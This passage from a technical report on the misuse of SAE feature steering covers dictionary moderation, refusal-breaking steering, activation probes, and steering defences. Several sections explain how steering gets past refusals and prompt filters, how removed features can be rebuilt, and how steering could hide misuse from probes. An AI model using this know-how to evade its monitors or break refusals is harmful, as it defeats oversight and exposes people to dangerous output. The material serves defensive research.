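|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's Llama dictionaries | Yes | Meta's Llama licence for the 70B dictionary | Goodfire's own API, with filters, until its deprecation in February 2026; Neuronpedia for the 70B model |
| Gemma Scope 2 | None announced | An open licence for the dictionaries; Google's list of banned uses for the models | A demo on Neuronpedia |
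| Misaligned persona features | No, they are the point of the release | Neuronpedia's general terms for its website | Neuronpedia, for the Llama model only |
| Qwen-Scope | None announced | A written ban on harmful use | None on Neuronpedia, which lets users browse the features |

### What did Goodfire remove?

According to McGrath, Goodfire removed features associated with harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. In all, it removed about 30% of the features in its Llama 3.1 8B dictionary and 3.5% of those in its Llama 3.3 70B dictionary.

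These figures include dead features, which never activate, and Goodfire doesn't count them separately. The difference between 30% and 3.5% therefore doesn't show that the smaller model had more harmful features. Goodfire trained both dictionaries on the same kind of chat data, so their shares of harmful features may well have been similar. If the shares were equal, they could be at most 3.5%, and dead features would make up at least 88% of what Goodfire removed from the 8B dictionary.

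Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crime. Goodfire traces them to the SAE's training data, LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. A publisher could filter such data before training an SAE, though the model would still represent the concepts and an SAE trained later might find them.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses some user prompts from the same collection for its chat-model dictionaries, so those dictionaries probably have some similar features. DeepMind illustrates its announcement with a feature that seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails. Goodfire might have removed a feature like that. DeepMind presents it as a way to see how a model recognises a scam, which is a reasonable use.

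### Why does removal leave refusals exposed?

Removing a feature blocks the most direct way to steer a model toward a subject. A user who searches for the subject finds no feature to amplify, and has to look for a substitute or build a steering direction from examples. This is a useful obstacle to casual users who combine steering with an innocent prompt.

Goodfire had already moderated its Llama 3.1 8B dictionary when Korznikov and colleagues took their features from it, but steering with most of those features still made the model answer at least one request it would otherwise refuse. An openly harmful request already states its subject, so the steering only has to disrupt the model's refusal.

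Goodfire chose features by what they represent, but how much a feature weakens refusals depends on its effect on the model's later layers. A publisher could test for this directly, but putting 100 harmful requests to the model for each feature in Qwen-Scope would produce about 3.7 billion answers.

### Can a user get a removed feature back?

Removal is also less complete than it looks, even for subjects. A dictionary has many more features than an activation has numbers, so the remaining directions can usually add up to the missing one. If a publisher removed pirate speech from the earlier toy dictionary, the directions for sea travel, questions and astronomy, in that order, would still produce it:

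(0.8, 0, −0.6) ≈ 1.33 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) − 1.25 × (0, 1, 0) + 2.08 × (0, 0.6, −0.8)

The user has to know the missing direction to work out the three multipliers, and anyone who knows it can enter it directly on a site that accepts custom vectors. The trick therefore matters mainly on interfaces that offer only listed features. Hosts of those interfaces can limit how many features a user combines, but this also restricts people who paint pictures or adjust several aspects of a style at once.

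Real dictionaries also contain near-duplicate features. Lieberum and colleagues describe feature splitting, in which a feature in a small SAE seems to break up into several more specialised ones in a larger SAE. They released dictionaries with about 16,000 to 524,000 features, partly so that others could study this. If a moderator removes the general feature for a subject from a large dictionary, narrower features on the same subject may remain.

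The same concept can also appear in several layers. When McDougall and colleagues tried to combine dictionaries from several layers into one, they kept picking features that represented nearly the same thing and had to develop a way to skip the repeats. A publisher who covers every layer would have to find a harmful concept in each layer where it appears. Goodfire's task was easier with Llama 3.3 70B because that dictionary covers a single layer.

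Finally, one publisher may release the kind of features that another removes. Goodfire removed features associated with malicious behaviour from its dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B. The misaligned persona release offers a different dictionary for the same model, with such features visible and steering enabled.

### What does removal cost researchers?

The features that a cautious publisher would remove are often the ones that safety researchers want. The Qwen Team used features for toxic text to build a classifier. They also looked for safety-related features that their training data rarely activated, then wrote new examples to cover them. In one comparison, replacing 4,000 general synthetic safety examples with 4,000 written this way raised the model's safety accuracy from 72% to 77.75%. This work could not be repeated with a dictionary that lacked the relevant features.

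Safety researchers can email Goodfire to request the features it removed, and McGrath writes that the company evaluates these requests carefully. He does not state the criteria or how many people have been approved, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the vetting is.

Vetting does little to prevent misuse when the model is small and open-weight, because a person Goodfire turned away could train another SAE in hours or days. It makes more sense for a closed model's dictionary, because outsiders cannot train a substitute without access to the model's activations.

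### Withholding labels or chat-model dictionaries

Goodfire also held back the labels for its Llama 3.3 dictionary. The download page has the numbered directions, but Goodfire sends anyone who wants the labels to the software for its API. While that arrangement lasted, a person with only the file needed some skill to find the direction for a particular subject, and Goodfire could decide which labels to show.

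The arrangement lasted only until November 2025, when Neuronpedia added the same dictionary, with automatic labels and a page for each feature. Neuronpedia also makes all such data available for export. A publisher who releases the directions should therefore expect someone else to label them.

Another option is to publish a dictionary only for a base model, the version that developers have not yet trained to chat and refuse. The Qwen Team did this for six of their seven models, but they do not present it as a safeguard, and it would be a weak one. Lieberum and colleagues took SAEs trained on a base Gemma model and used them to rebuild the chat version's activations, then replaced the originals with the rebuilt ones. The chat model predicted text almost as well as it did with SAEs trained on its own activations. The base SAEs rebuilt the activations somewhat less accurately, but the result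 suggests that a determined user could use many of the base model's features to steer the chat model.

For every Gemma Scope 2 dictionary for a base model, DeepMind also provides one adapted to the chat model, so users don't have to adapt the dictionaries themselves. It does this because it wants researchers to study refusals and jailbreaks, the attacks that get around refusals.

### What do the written rules forbid?

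The Qwen Team are unusually frank in acknowledging that interpretability research "does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse". They urge people not to use their models or dictionaries in ways that violate human ethical values. They also prohibit using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for purposes other than scientific research, and making or spreading harmful information, such as pornographic, violent, discriminatory or incendiary content. Violators automatically lose their authorisation and bear any legal liability, and the project owner has the final say on what the statement means.

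The first prohibition is hard to interpret. On a strict reading, it could cover a company that steers a Qwen model to improve a product, yet the paper's title calls the features "development tools". Alibaba Cloud promotes the release for the same purpose, and lists the ability to control a model's output "without requiring explicit natural language instructions" as one of its main attractions. This ability also lets steering get past a prompt filter, but the announcement does not mention misuse.

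The Qwen Team also observe in *Qwen-Scope* that "undesirable behaviors are easier to induce than correct ones". They had little success steering a model towards better answers during training, so they steered it into endless repetition instead, to teach it to avoid repeating itself. Their remark concerns repetition, not dangerous content, but the same imbalance helps attackers, because breaking a refusal takes less precision than improving a chain of reasoning.

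The ban also appears on the download page for at least one of the dictionaries, directly below instructions for running a demo on the user's own computer. Qwen can't monitor anyone who follows those instructions. The ban may deter companies that worry about lawsuits, and it gives Alibaba grounds to complain to a website that hosts a harmful tool. It can't stop someone working alone, who has no reason to identify themselves.

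By contrast, McDougall and colleagues released Google DeepMind's dictionaries under CC BY 4.0, which lets people use and adapt them for almost any purpose if they give credit. The *Gemma Scope 2* download page adds no restrictions on use. The company's forum post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, recommends particular dictionaries for steering but doesn't discuss misuse. Both technical papers suggest research on finding new jailbreaks, as well as on detecting and fixing them.

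The open licence changes less than it seems to, because steering with a dictionary also requires the model. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* prohibit a separate list of uses, and those terms still apply to anyone who steers Gemma. Goodfire made the link explicit by applying Meta's Llama licence to its 70B dictionary. A separate ban on misusing the dictionary would mostly repeat the model's licence, and someone willing to break one would probably break the other.

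### Neuronpedia's rules

Written rules are easier to enforce on a hosted service, where the host can close an account. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) has brief, informal rules. It prohibits illegal activity, though Neuronpedia says it is unsure how the service could be used for that. It also prohibits users from being mean to one another and lets Neuronpedia ban those who are abusive or harmful to other users.

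That was an understandable view of a research website in January 2025, when Neuronpedia last updated the terms. By the end of that year, the site offered steering for Llama 3.3 70B and for the misaligned persona features. The terms have no rule about what users may steer a model to produce. A rule against harmful outputs would be easy to add, and would let Neuronpedia act against someone who made abusive text that was legal and bothered no other user.

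Goodfire's *Terms of Use* (2024) for its website are stricter but no more specific. They require lawful use, forbid exploiting minors and let the company suspend anyone for any reason. They also forbid automated access to the website. That could slow down someone trying one feature after another, but it would also apply to an outside researcher who wanted to test the site thoroughly.

Neuronpedia also saves steering results, which could help in an investigation. It saves them so that a page loads quickly when the user returns, and other people can't browse them unless the user shares a link. Its policy does not mention checking them for misuse. Users who feel paranoid can sign up with a throwaway account, according to the policy, so a banned user could easily come back.

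### Filters and limits on a hosted service

An output filter has a clear advantage over removing features because it applies equally to labelled features, combinations and custom vectors. Korznikov and colleagues' case study showed that Goodfire's filters had gaps, but outsiders cannot tell how large the gaps were because Goodfire published no error rates.

A company that builds safeguards such as filters into a service and also publishes the underlying files should assume that the files will outlast the safeguards. In February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had deprecated its demo and API, and gave no reason. The dictionaries remained available elsewhere, and Neuronpedia had enabled steering with the Llama 3.3 dictionary three months earlier. Neuronpedia's terms and its November update mention no filters, although it may have some.

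A host can also limit how strongly users steer. The limit has to take the model into account, since the same push can overwhelm one model and barely affect another. It also has to cover all the features together, or users could stay under the limit with each one and exceed it with several. A sensible measure compares the total push with the length of the original activation:

r = |α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …| / |h|

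Here h is the activation, each d is a feature's direction and each α is its strength. Suppose h is (1.6, 1.0, 1.3), with a length of about 2.29. A push of 2 along the pirate-speech direction, which has length 1, gives r = 2 / 2.29, or about 0.87. Adding a push of 2 along the sea-travel direction, which is at right angles to pirate speech, raises the total push to about 2.83 and r to about 1.23. A cap of 1 on r would allow either push alone but block both together.

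A cap on steering strength is hard to set. In their case study on Goodfire's API, Korznikov and colleagues used the default settings, so a cap that permitted the defaults would not have stopped them. A lower cap would make the tool worse for legitimate users, many of whom steer because they want a visible effect. Limits on strength are probably more useful for preventing broken output than for protecting refusals.

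Restricting the choice of features works better if the list is very short, as in Anthropic's Golden Gate demonstration, because the host can test every setting before the public uses it. A host with tens of thousands of features can't test every setting, and there are far more possible combinations.

The strictest limit is not to run the model. Neuronpedia lets visitors browse the features of *Qwen-Scope*, but it has not enabled inference, so they cannot run the model on their own text. Its *Qwen3.5-27B* page has the same restriction and a button for requesting a change, so the reason is probably the cost of computing rather than safety. A publisher worried about a capable model could deliberately impose the same restriction. Researchers could then read the labels and examples and report mistakes, but to steer the model they would have to download it and run it themselves. If the model were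 closed, outsiders could not download it, so a browse-only page would give them no way to steer it.

### Testing the safeguards

Goodfire also worked with Haize Labs, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, on using steering to expose vulnerabilities. McGrath promised regular safety audits, and Goodfire planned evaluations as the basis for a Responsible Scaling Plan, a policy that ties safeguards to a model's abilities. But Goodfire's posts on moderation do not compare compliance rates with and without the removed features.

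A researcher with vetted access could make this comparison fairly simply, by steering the same model with the full dictionary and with the moderated one on two sets of prompts. Innocent prompts would show whether removing features makes it harder to introduce a harmful subject, and openly harmful prompts would show whether it helps preserve refusals. Publishers could run the same comparison before deciding how much of a dictionary to remove.

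## Can monitors that read activations detect misuse?

Monitors that read activations catch much of the misuse attempted through text, and they cost far less to run than a second language model. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, which makes the open-weight model Beam, tested their monitors on written attacks, so how well monitors work while a user is steering mostly has to be inferred.

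### How a probe scores an activation

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

s = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Training adjusts w and b on activations from examples labelled harmful or harmless. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−s), turns the score s into a number between 0 and 1, and the monitor flags the activation if that number is above a threshold.

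Suppose an invented pirate-speech probe has w = (1, 0, −1) and b = −1. For the activation from the earlier toy example, (1.6, 1.0, 1.3), its score is 1.6 − 1.3 − 1 = −0.7, which a sigmoid converts to 0.33. Steering towards pirate speech changed the activation to (3.2, 1.0, 0.1), which scores 2.1, or 0.89 after the sigmoid. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the steered activation.

A model computes an activation for every token, so a monitor that scores each one has to combine many scores. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* learns from scores averaged over 16 neighbouring tokens, which keeps one odd token from flagging a whole conversation. Averaging over too much text causes missed attacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a linear probe that averaged over the entire prompt missed 99% of the attacks placed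 in very long prompts.

Probes take little extra compute because they read activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on every layer of a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

### Rules on SAE features

A feature dictionary can also serve as a monitor. The toxicity classifier in *Qwen-Scope* has no trained weights at all beyond those of the SAE. For each feature, the Qwen Team calculated

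Δ = (share of toxic texts that activate the feature) − (share of clean texts that activate it)

They kept up to ten features with the highest Δ in a layer and flagged a text if any of them was active on any token. A reviewer can trace each flag to a particular feature and word, which is harder with a probe that mixes thousands of numbers.

The team tested this on two Qwen3 models in 13 languages: English, Russian, Ukrainian, German, Spanish, Italian, French, Tatar, Hindi, Arabic, Amharic, Chinese and Japanese. Each language had about 5,000 texts, half of them toxic, with 4,000 for choosing features and 1,000 for testing. In English, the best layer reached an F1 above 0.90 out of a possible 1 in both models, and using more than a few features helped little. Features chosen on English texts also worked well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic and Chinese and worst in Amharic. Choosing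 features with a tenth of the data kept about 99% of the performance.

The F1 score is limited evidence of how well this method would work on live traffic. On a test set that is half toxic, a classifier can reach an F1 of 0.90 while wrongly flagging 10% of the clean texts, which is too many for a public service. The models were also processing existing comments, so the test does not show how the rule performs on text that a steered model is writing.

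Other work suggests that SAE features make good inputs for trained probes. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) finds that SAE-based probes beat probes on raw activations when computing power is limited. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes SAE probes that check the traffic of Rakuten's AI agents for personal information. These probes transferred from synthetic training data to real data much better than other probes did.

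### What have laboratories disclosed about probes in production?

One Anthropic system uses a linear probe to score every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Suspicious exchanges go to a separate classifier, and the final score is a weighted average of the two scores. In December 2025, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic ran the system on live traffic as a shadow deployment, scoring requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. False alarms therefore made up at most 0.05% of traffic, since the flagged share includes any real abuse.

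Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model, which is 3.5% of what the previous pair of filters added. People recruited to attack it made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. In an earlier study, from 2025, Anthropic found that a monitor that used one extra layer of computation could slightly outperform a separate classifier that added about 25% to the computing, but warned that the result still needed testing against attackers who adapt.

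Google DeepMind has put probes that detect cyberattack requests into the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of errors, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Classifying prompts with their chosen probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as classifying them with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table compares the two on test sets because the paper gives no error rates from live use.

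| Test prompts | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding requests | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security questions | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Legitimate security conversations | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Direct requests | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 3.03% | 6.06% |
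| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Requests built up over several turns | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The probe did worst on attacks that hid their purpose. Sending the most uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors overall than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Reflection AI's more elaborate probe has a small memory that carries information from one token to the next. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained it on more than a million labelled passages from conversations in which Beam and other models used software tools. On new conversations, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations, many of which dealt with security. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, it flagged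 0.56%. A stricter threshold cut this last rate to 0.09%, but the probe then caught only 65.0% of harmful passages.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. When they counted flagged attacks as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so someone who could test attacks against it would probably succeed more often. With 64 users at once, the probe reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when it shared a processor with the model and by 0.6% when it had its own.

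### How many flags would be correct?

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. If p is the share of requests that are abusive, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then the share of flags that are correct is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are abusive, and its monitor detects 90% of abuse with a 1% false alarm rate. The monitor flags 90 of the abusive requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 0.9% of its 10,089 flags are correct.

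A host that automatically blocked every flagged request would turn away 111 innocent requests for each abusive one it stopped. Sending them all to human reviewers isn't much better, because the reviews would take 168 hours at one minute each. Lowering the false alarm rate helps far more than raising the detection rate. With a false alarm rate of 0.05%, the monitor would flag about 500 harmless requests, and 15% of its flags would be correct. If it instead detected all 100 abusive requests but kept the 1% false alarm rate, only 1% of its flags would be correct.

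This is why Anthropic and Google DeepMind use a probe to decide which requests get a second check. If the second check also caught 90% of abusive requests and flagged 1% of harmless ones, and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, 81 abusive requests and about 100 harmless ones would still be flagged. A person could review those in three hours. Real classifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less alike than those of two text classifiers.

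The host also has to choose when the probe acts. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software that can run a probe inline or alongside the model. An inline probe can stop an answer before the next token, but the user has to wait for it. A probe that runs alongside the model adds no delay but may finish too late to stop anything, so it suits review better than blocking. For inline probes, the host must also decide whether an answer continues if the probe takes too long.

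When the monitor flags a steered answer, the host can rerun the prompt without steering and return that answer, which is a milder response than blocking. An innocent user loses the steering effect but still gets a reply. Someone who combined an innocent prompt with a harmful feature gets a harmless answer, and someone who used steering to weaken a refusal gets the refusal.

Abuse may also be more common among people who steer than among ordinary chatbot users. If one steered request in 100 were abusive, about 48% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. No public data show the real share, and a host would need that figure before choosing a threshold.

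### What does steering do to a probe?

Steering can expose misuse to a probe or hide it. For a linear probe that reads the layer where the user steers, the new score is

s′ = w·(h + αd) + b = s + α(w·d)

Steering with strength α along direction d changes the probe's score by α(w·d), where w is the probe's weights. In the toy example, w·d is 1.4 for pirate speech, so steering with α = 2 raised the score by 2.8. If a user steers towards a harmful concept that the probe covers, w·d should be positive, and the probe might flag the request before the model generates any text, even though the prompt is innocent.

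The same amount of steering towards sea travel lowers the pirate score by 0.4, and steering towards questions doesn't change it. A user who weakens a refusal by steering with an unrelated feature may therefore leave the harm score unchanged or lower it. The formula doesn't hold for probes that read later layers or have extra steps, like those of Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and their scores on steered activations are harder to predict.

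Steering strongly along other features could also make a monitored SAE feature inactive, so a rule based on that feature would miss it. In the toy dictionary, TopK keeps only the two highest-scoring features. Before steering, these were sea travel and questions. After steering, they are pirate speech and sea travel, and questions is inactive although its score is still 1.0.

The ideas that steering could expose misuse to probes or hide it from them are both inferred from how probes work. The closest evidence for hiding comes from Xiong and colleagues, whose helpfulness steering made many harmful requests look harmless in a rough plot of the activations. Google DeepMind's results show that a probe can fail when its inputs differ from its training data, even without steering. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) makes the related point that a monitor depends on the internal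 geometry of one version of a model. This applies to steering only by analogy, because steering doesn't change the model's parameters, but steering also moves activations into regions that the probe's training data may not have covered.

Placing the probe on a layer before the steered one partly solves this problem. Adding a direction at one layer affects earlier layers only through the words the model goes on to write, so a probe on an earlier layer reads the same activations that an unsteered model would have for the same text. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe partly on conversations written by other models, so it should work about as well on this text as on any other. However, like an output filter, it can detect a harm supplied by steering only once that harm appears in the answer.

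A host could run one probe before the steered layer and another after it, since each takes so little compute. The host would have to stop users from steering the layers that the first probe reads. That probe would also lose some accuracy because it couldn't read the later layers. In Anthropic's tests, probes worked best when they could read every layer.

Training the later probe on steered activations might also help. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, tried something similar with detectors that read text. They steered two OLMo models to produce toxic, sycophantic, hallucinated and unfaithful answers, then trained detectors on them. For three of the four problems, the best steered examples made a better detector than prompted examples did. However, only 41 of 136 steering set-ups beat prompting, partly because stronger steering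 made the answers more alike, so a host would need to choose its steered examples carefully.

### Can a model learn to report steering?

Fine-tuning can teach a language model to report that someone has added a direction to its activations, but it also makes the model easier to steer. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether a concept had been injected and, if so, which one. They trained the models on 500 concepts, plus examples with random noise or no injection, and tested them on 121 new concepts.

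The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. Before training, it had detected 7.9%. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%. None of the models raised a false alarm on the 125 clean inputs, but with so few inputs, the true rate could be as high as about 2.4%, or about 24,000 false alarms per million unsteered requests.

Detection worked only for directions similar to those used in training, which Fonseca Rivera and Africa calculated as differences between average activations. Gemma 2 9B detected 89% of such directions. Three statistical methods produced quite different directions (cosine similarity below 0.3), and the model detected only 1% to 9% of those. The comparison did not include SAE features, so a host can't assume the method works on them.

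The models also learned to ignore random noise. Gemma reported it as an injected concept only 6% of the time, which counts as a success in the paper. For a host worried about steering that breaks refusals, that result is closer to a 94% miss rate, because in tests by Korznikov and colleagues, random directions broke refusals about as often as features did.

Training models to detect injections did not help them resist steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered the original and trained versions of five models toward wrong answers to 150 factual questions. The trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points more often than the originals, partly because strong steering often turned the originals' answers into nonsense, while the trained versions remained fluent.

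The safety results were worse. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of 100 harmful requests before the training and 23% after it. When steered towards compliance, the trained version complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every strength. Gemma also lost much of its general ability, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

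On a hosted interface, a detector of this kind would mostly give the host information it already has, since the host applies the steering. It might be useful for custom vectors, which have no labels. The host could inject the vector into a separate trained copy of the model and ask which concept it represents, while users kept talking to the original. Someone running a downloaded model would have no reason to use the detector.

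### Checking the steering settings

A host can also log and check which features a user changed, how strongly, and with which prompt. Checking feature labels works best when a user gets past a prompt filter by steering toward a subject instead of naming it, because an accurate label can reveal that subject. It does little to protect refusals. Korznikov and colleagues found that the features that weaken refusals most can have harmless labels and almost no overlap with the refusal direction.

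The log is more useful for tracking what users do over time. Someone who repeatedly sends the same refused request with different features is probably trying to break the refusal, regardless of how those features are labeled. Safety researchers do this too, so the pattern is a better reason for a review than for an automatic ban. The log would also let a host trace a harmful output to the settings that produced it.

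Since steering almost any feature might weaken a refusal, a host could apply a stricter prompt filter whenever the steering strength for any feature is above zero. Prompt filters work best on openly harmful requests, and the extra false alarms would affect only people who steer.

The host could also compare the steered answer with an unsteered one. If the model refuses a request without steering and answers it with steering, the steering has weakened the refusal. The host doesn't need to know which feature was responsible or how it did so. For models that answer immediately, the first few words of the unsteered reply would usually be enough, so the check would take much less compute than generating a second full answer. It would not catch an innocent prompt combined with a harmful feature, because the model has no reason to refuse the prompt with or without steering.

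## Can a model be made to stay safe under steering?

Published defences make steering attacks harder, but none has been shown to withstand a user who can choose any steering direction and strength. Developers can steer a model towards safety while it runs, or train it to keep refusing when someone changes its activations. They usually test these defences with hostile prompts, but a model that resists those prompts can still comply with harmful requests when someone steers it.

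### Turning up refusal

A host can use steering to strengthen a model's refusals as well as weaken them. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified one refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They compared two steering strengths with an instruction telling the model to consider safety before answering.

| Measure | No defence | Moderate steering | Strong steering | Safety instruction |
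|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Success of a jailbreak spread over several messages | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Steering made the model much safer on these prompts but much less useful. The last two rows are surprising because the questions are harmless and the model refused none of them, yet it got more of them wrong. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options, so 36% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and the steered model chose option C far more often than any other.

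The damage does not seem specific to refusal. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy, accuracy could fall even further, and one answer credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards refusal raised its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 60% to 80% but also lowered its MMLU score from 68% to 59%. *PatchBench* (2026) reports the same pattern for a refusal direction made without an SAE.

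O'Brien and colleagues suggest using a prompt classifier to apply defensive steering only when a prompt looks suspicious, which would leave most ordinary users unaffected. But on a steering interface this brings back the filter gap, because an innocent prompt would never trigger the defence.

All these tests used hostile prompts. None measured what happens when the host turns refusal up and a user turns it down.

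### Choosing features by statistical test

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) got a better trade-off by choosing features more carefully and using many more of them. Their method, CC-Delta, is based on the observation that many jailbreaks wrap a harmful request in a template, such as a role-play, without changing the request itself. The model refuses the bare request but answers the wrapped one, so its activations on those same words must differ.

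For each pair of prompts, CC-Delta averages the feature scores over the words of the request and subtracts:

d = (average scores in the bare request) − (average scores for the same words inside the jailbreak)

It then looks for features that shift in a consistent direction across many pairs. Features that change in more than 95% of pairs are dropped, since they probably reflect the templates' style. The rest go through a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether a typical shift differs from zero, with a correction for testing tens of thousands of features at once. The survivors are ranked by

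R = |median of d| / (standard deviation of d + a small constant)

Suppose one feature shifts by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in three pairs, and another by 0.1, 0.5 and 3.0. Both have a median shift of 0.5, but the standard deviations are 0.1 and about 1.57. The first feature scores about 5 and the second about 0.3, so the feature with the steadier shift ranks much higher.

While the model runs, CC-Delta adds the average shift back to the chosen features. This moves the activations towards those of the bare request, which the model already refuses. The correction is equivalent to adding one fixed vector, so it adds very little computation.

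Assogba and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on twelve fixed jailbreaks, plus PAIR, in which another language model keeps revising the prompt in response to the target's answers. They had chosen the features using only five of the jailbreaks. To compare defences fairly, they limited how far each of three measures of usefulness (MMLU, fluency and a test of following instructions) could fall, then picked each method's safest setting within that limit.

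CC-Delta gave a better trade-off than the same kind of correction applied to raw activations, on all four models and on jailbreaks that were not used to develop it. Its main drawback was that the models got worse at following instructions, roughly in step with the gain in safety. Most of the models kept most of their general knowledge. Good results often required tens or hundreds of features, which may explain why amplifying a single one damaged Phi-3 Mini so much.

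The method also depends on the selection step. Without the word matching and the statistical ranking, safety scores were high but usefulness collapsed. A model that writes nonsense gives no harmful answers, so a high safety score alone does not show that a defense works.

CC-Delta's tests covered only prompt-based attacks, including PAIR, and the method may not carry over to steering. It restores the model's representation of a request that a template has disguised, then relies on refusal training to make the model refuse. A user who steers the model can leave the request undisguised and disrupt the refusal instead.

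### Can safety steering outweigh a user's steering?

Stronger steering in the opposite direction can overpower a fixed correction. If the host adds 1 unit along a safety direction and the user's steering subtracts 3, the model ends up 2 units lower along that direction than it started. A user who can enter their own vectors could cancel the correction exactly.

A correction that adapts to the activation should do better. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, measure how far each token's activation points along a direction for honesty, and change it only if it falls below a threshold. One of their rules is

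h′ = h + (s − ρ)v, if ρ < m

Here v is the honesty direction, with length 1, ρ is the activation's current reading along it, m is the threshold and s is the target. If m = 0 and s = 1, the rule leaves an ordinary token with a reading of 0.6 unchanged, because 0.6 is above the threshold. If a user's steering lowers that reading by 3, to −2.4, a fixed correction of 1 raises it only to −1.4, while this rule sets it to 1. The rule would still set the reading to 1 if the steering were stronger.

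That advantage is an inference from the formula, because Herbster and colleagues did not test the method against opposing steering. They tested it on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.6 27B with system prompts that told the models to be dishonest or dismissive, and on models that fine-tuning had made deceptive. With the dishonest prompts, steering raised Llama's honesty score to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, and its answers stayed coherent. The selective rules generally harmed the model's other abilities less than uniform steering did, and caused less repetition in long conversations.

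The rule would also have two weaknesses on a steering interface. It has to run after the user's change, or the user can undo it at a later layer. It also protects only one direction, and steering along many others can break refusals.

Holding a set of SAE features at safe values has a related problem. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, tested whether this prevents a behaviour, including a case where the held features were for refusal. They conclude that it can suppress the behaviour without removing the model's ability to produce it, and that the behaviour can return while the features are still held. Their test changed activations directly, which is closer to what a steering user does than a jailbreak prompt is, but it assumed fuller access to the model than most hosted interfaces give. Holding features can still make an attack harder, but a host should keep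 its other checks in place.

*REINS* (2026) suppresses features that support a harmful answer and separately amplifies a fixed set of refusal features. It chooses which features to suppress for each prompt, using the beginning of the model's answer because the prompt may disguise what the user wants. Using the answer this way could in principle also help with the filter gap, but the method was designed for disguised requests.

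Some models resist steering a little on their own. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that sometimes corrected itself partway through an answer while SAE features were steering it off topic. This happened at intermediate strengths; weak steering had little effect, and strong steering made the answers incoherent. However, returning to the subject is a different skill from refusing, and if the request was harmful, an answer that returns to it may be exactly what the user wants.

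### Image models

The same problem is harder in image generators because a harmful idea can enter at several stages. In a diffusion transformer, the text encoder represents the requested content, the middle layers link it to parts of the picture, and the later layers handle layout and texture. A correction at one stage may come too early or too late.

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SafeDIG. Before training anything, SafeDIG chooses which stage of the model to steer. It compares the model's activations on pairs of safe and harmful prompts, and scores each possible position by how clearly the difference reflects the harmful subject, how closely it relates to the picture, and how stable a correction there would be. It then trains an SAE on those differences.

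To cover a new kind of harm, SafeDIG keeps the encoder and retrains only the decoder on a small number of examples. During generation it can blend each activation with a safer version,

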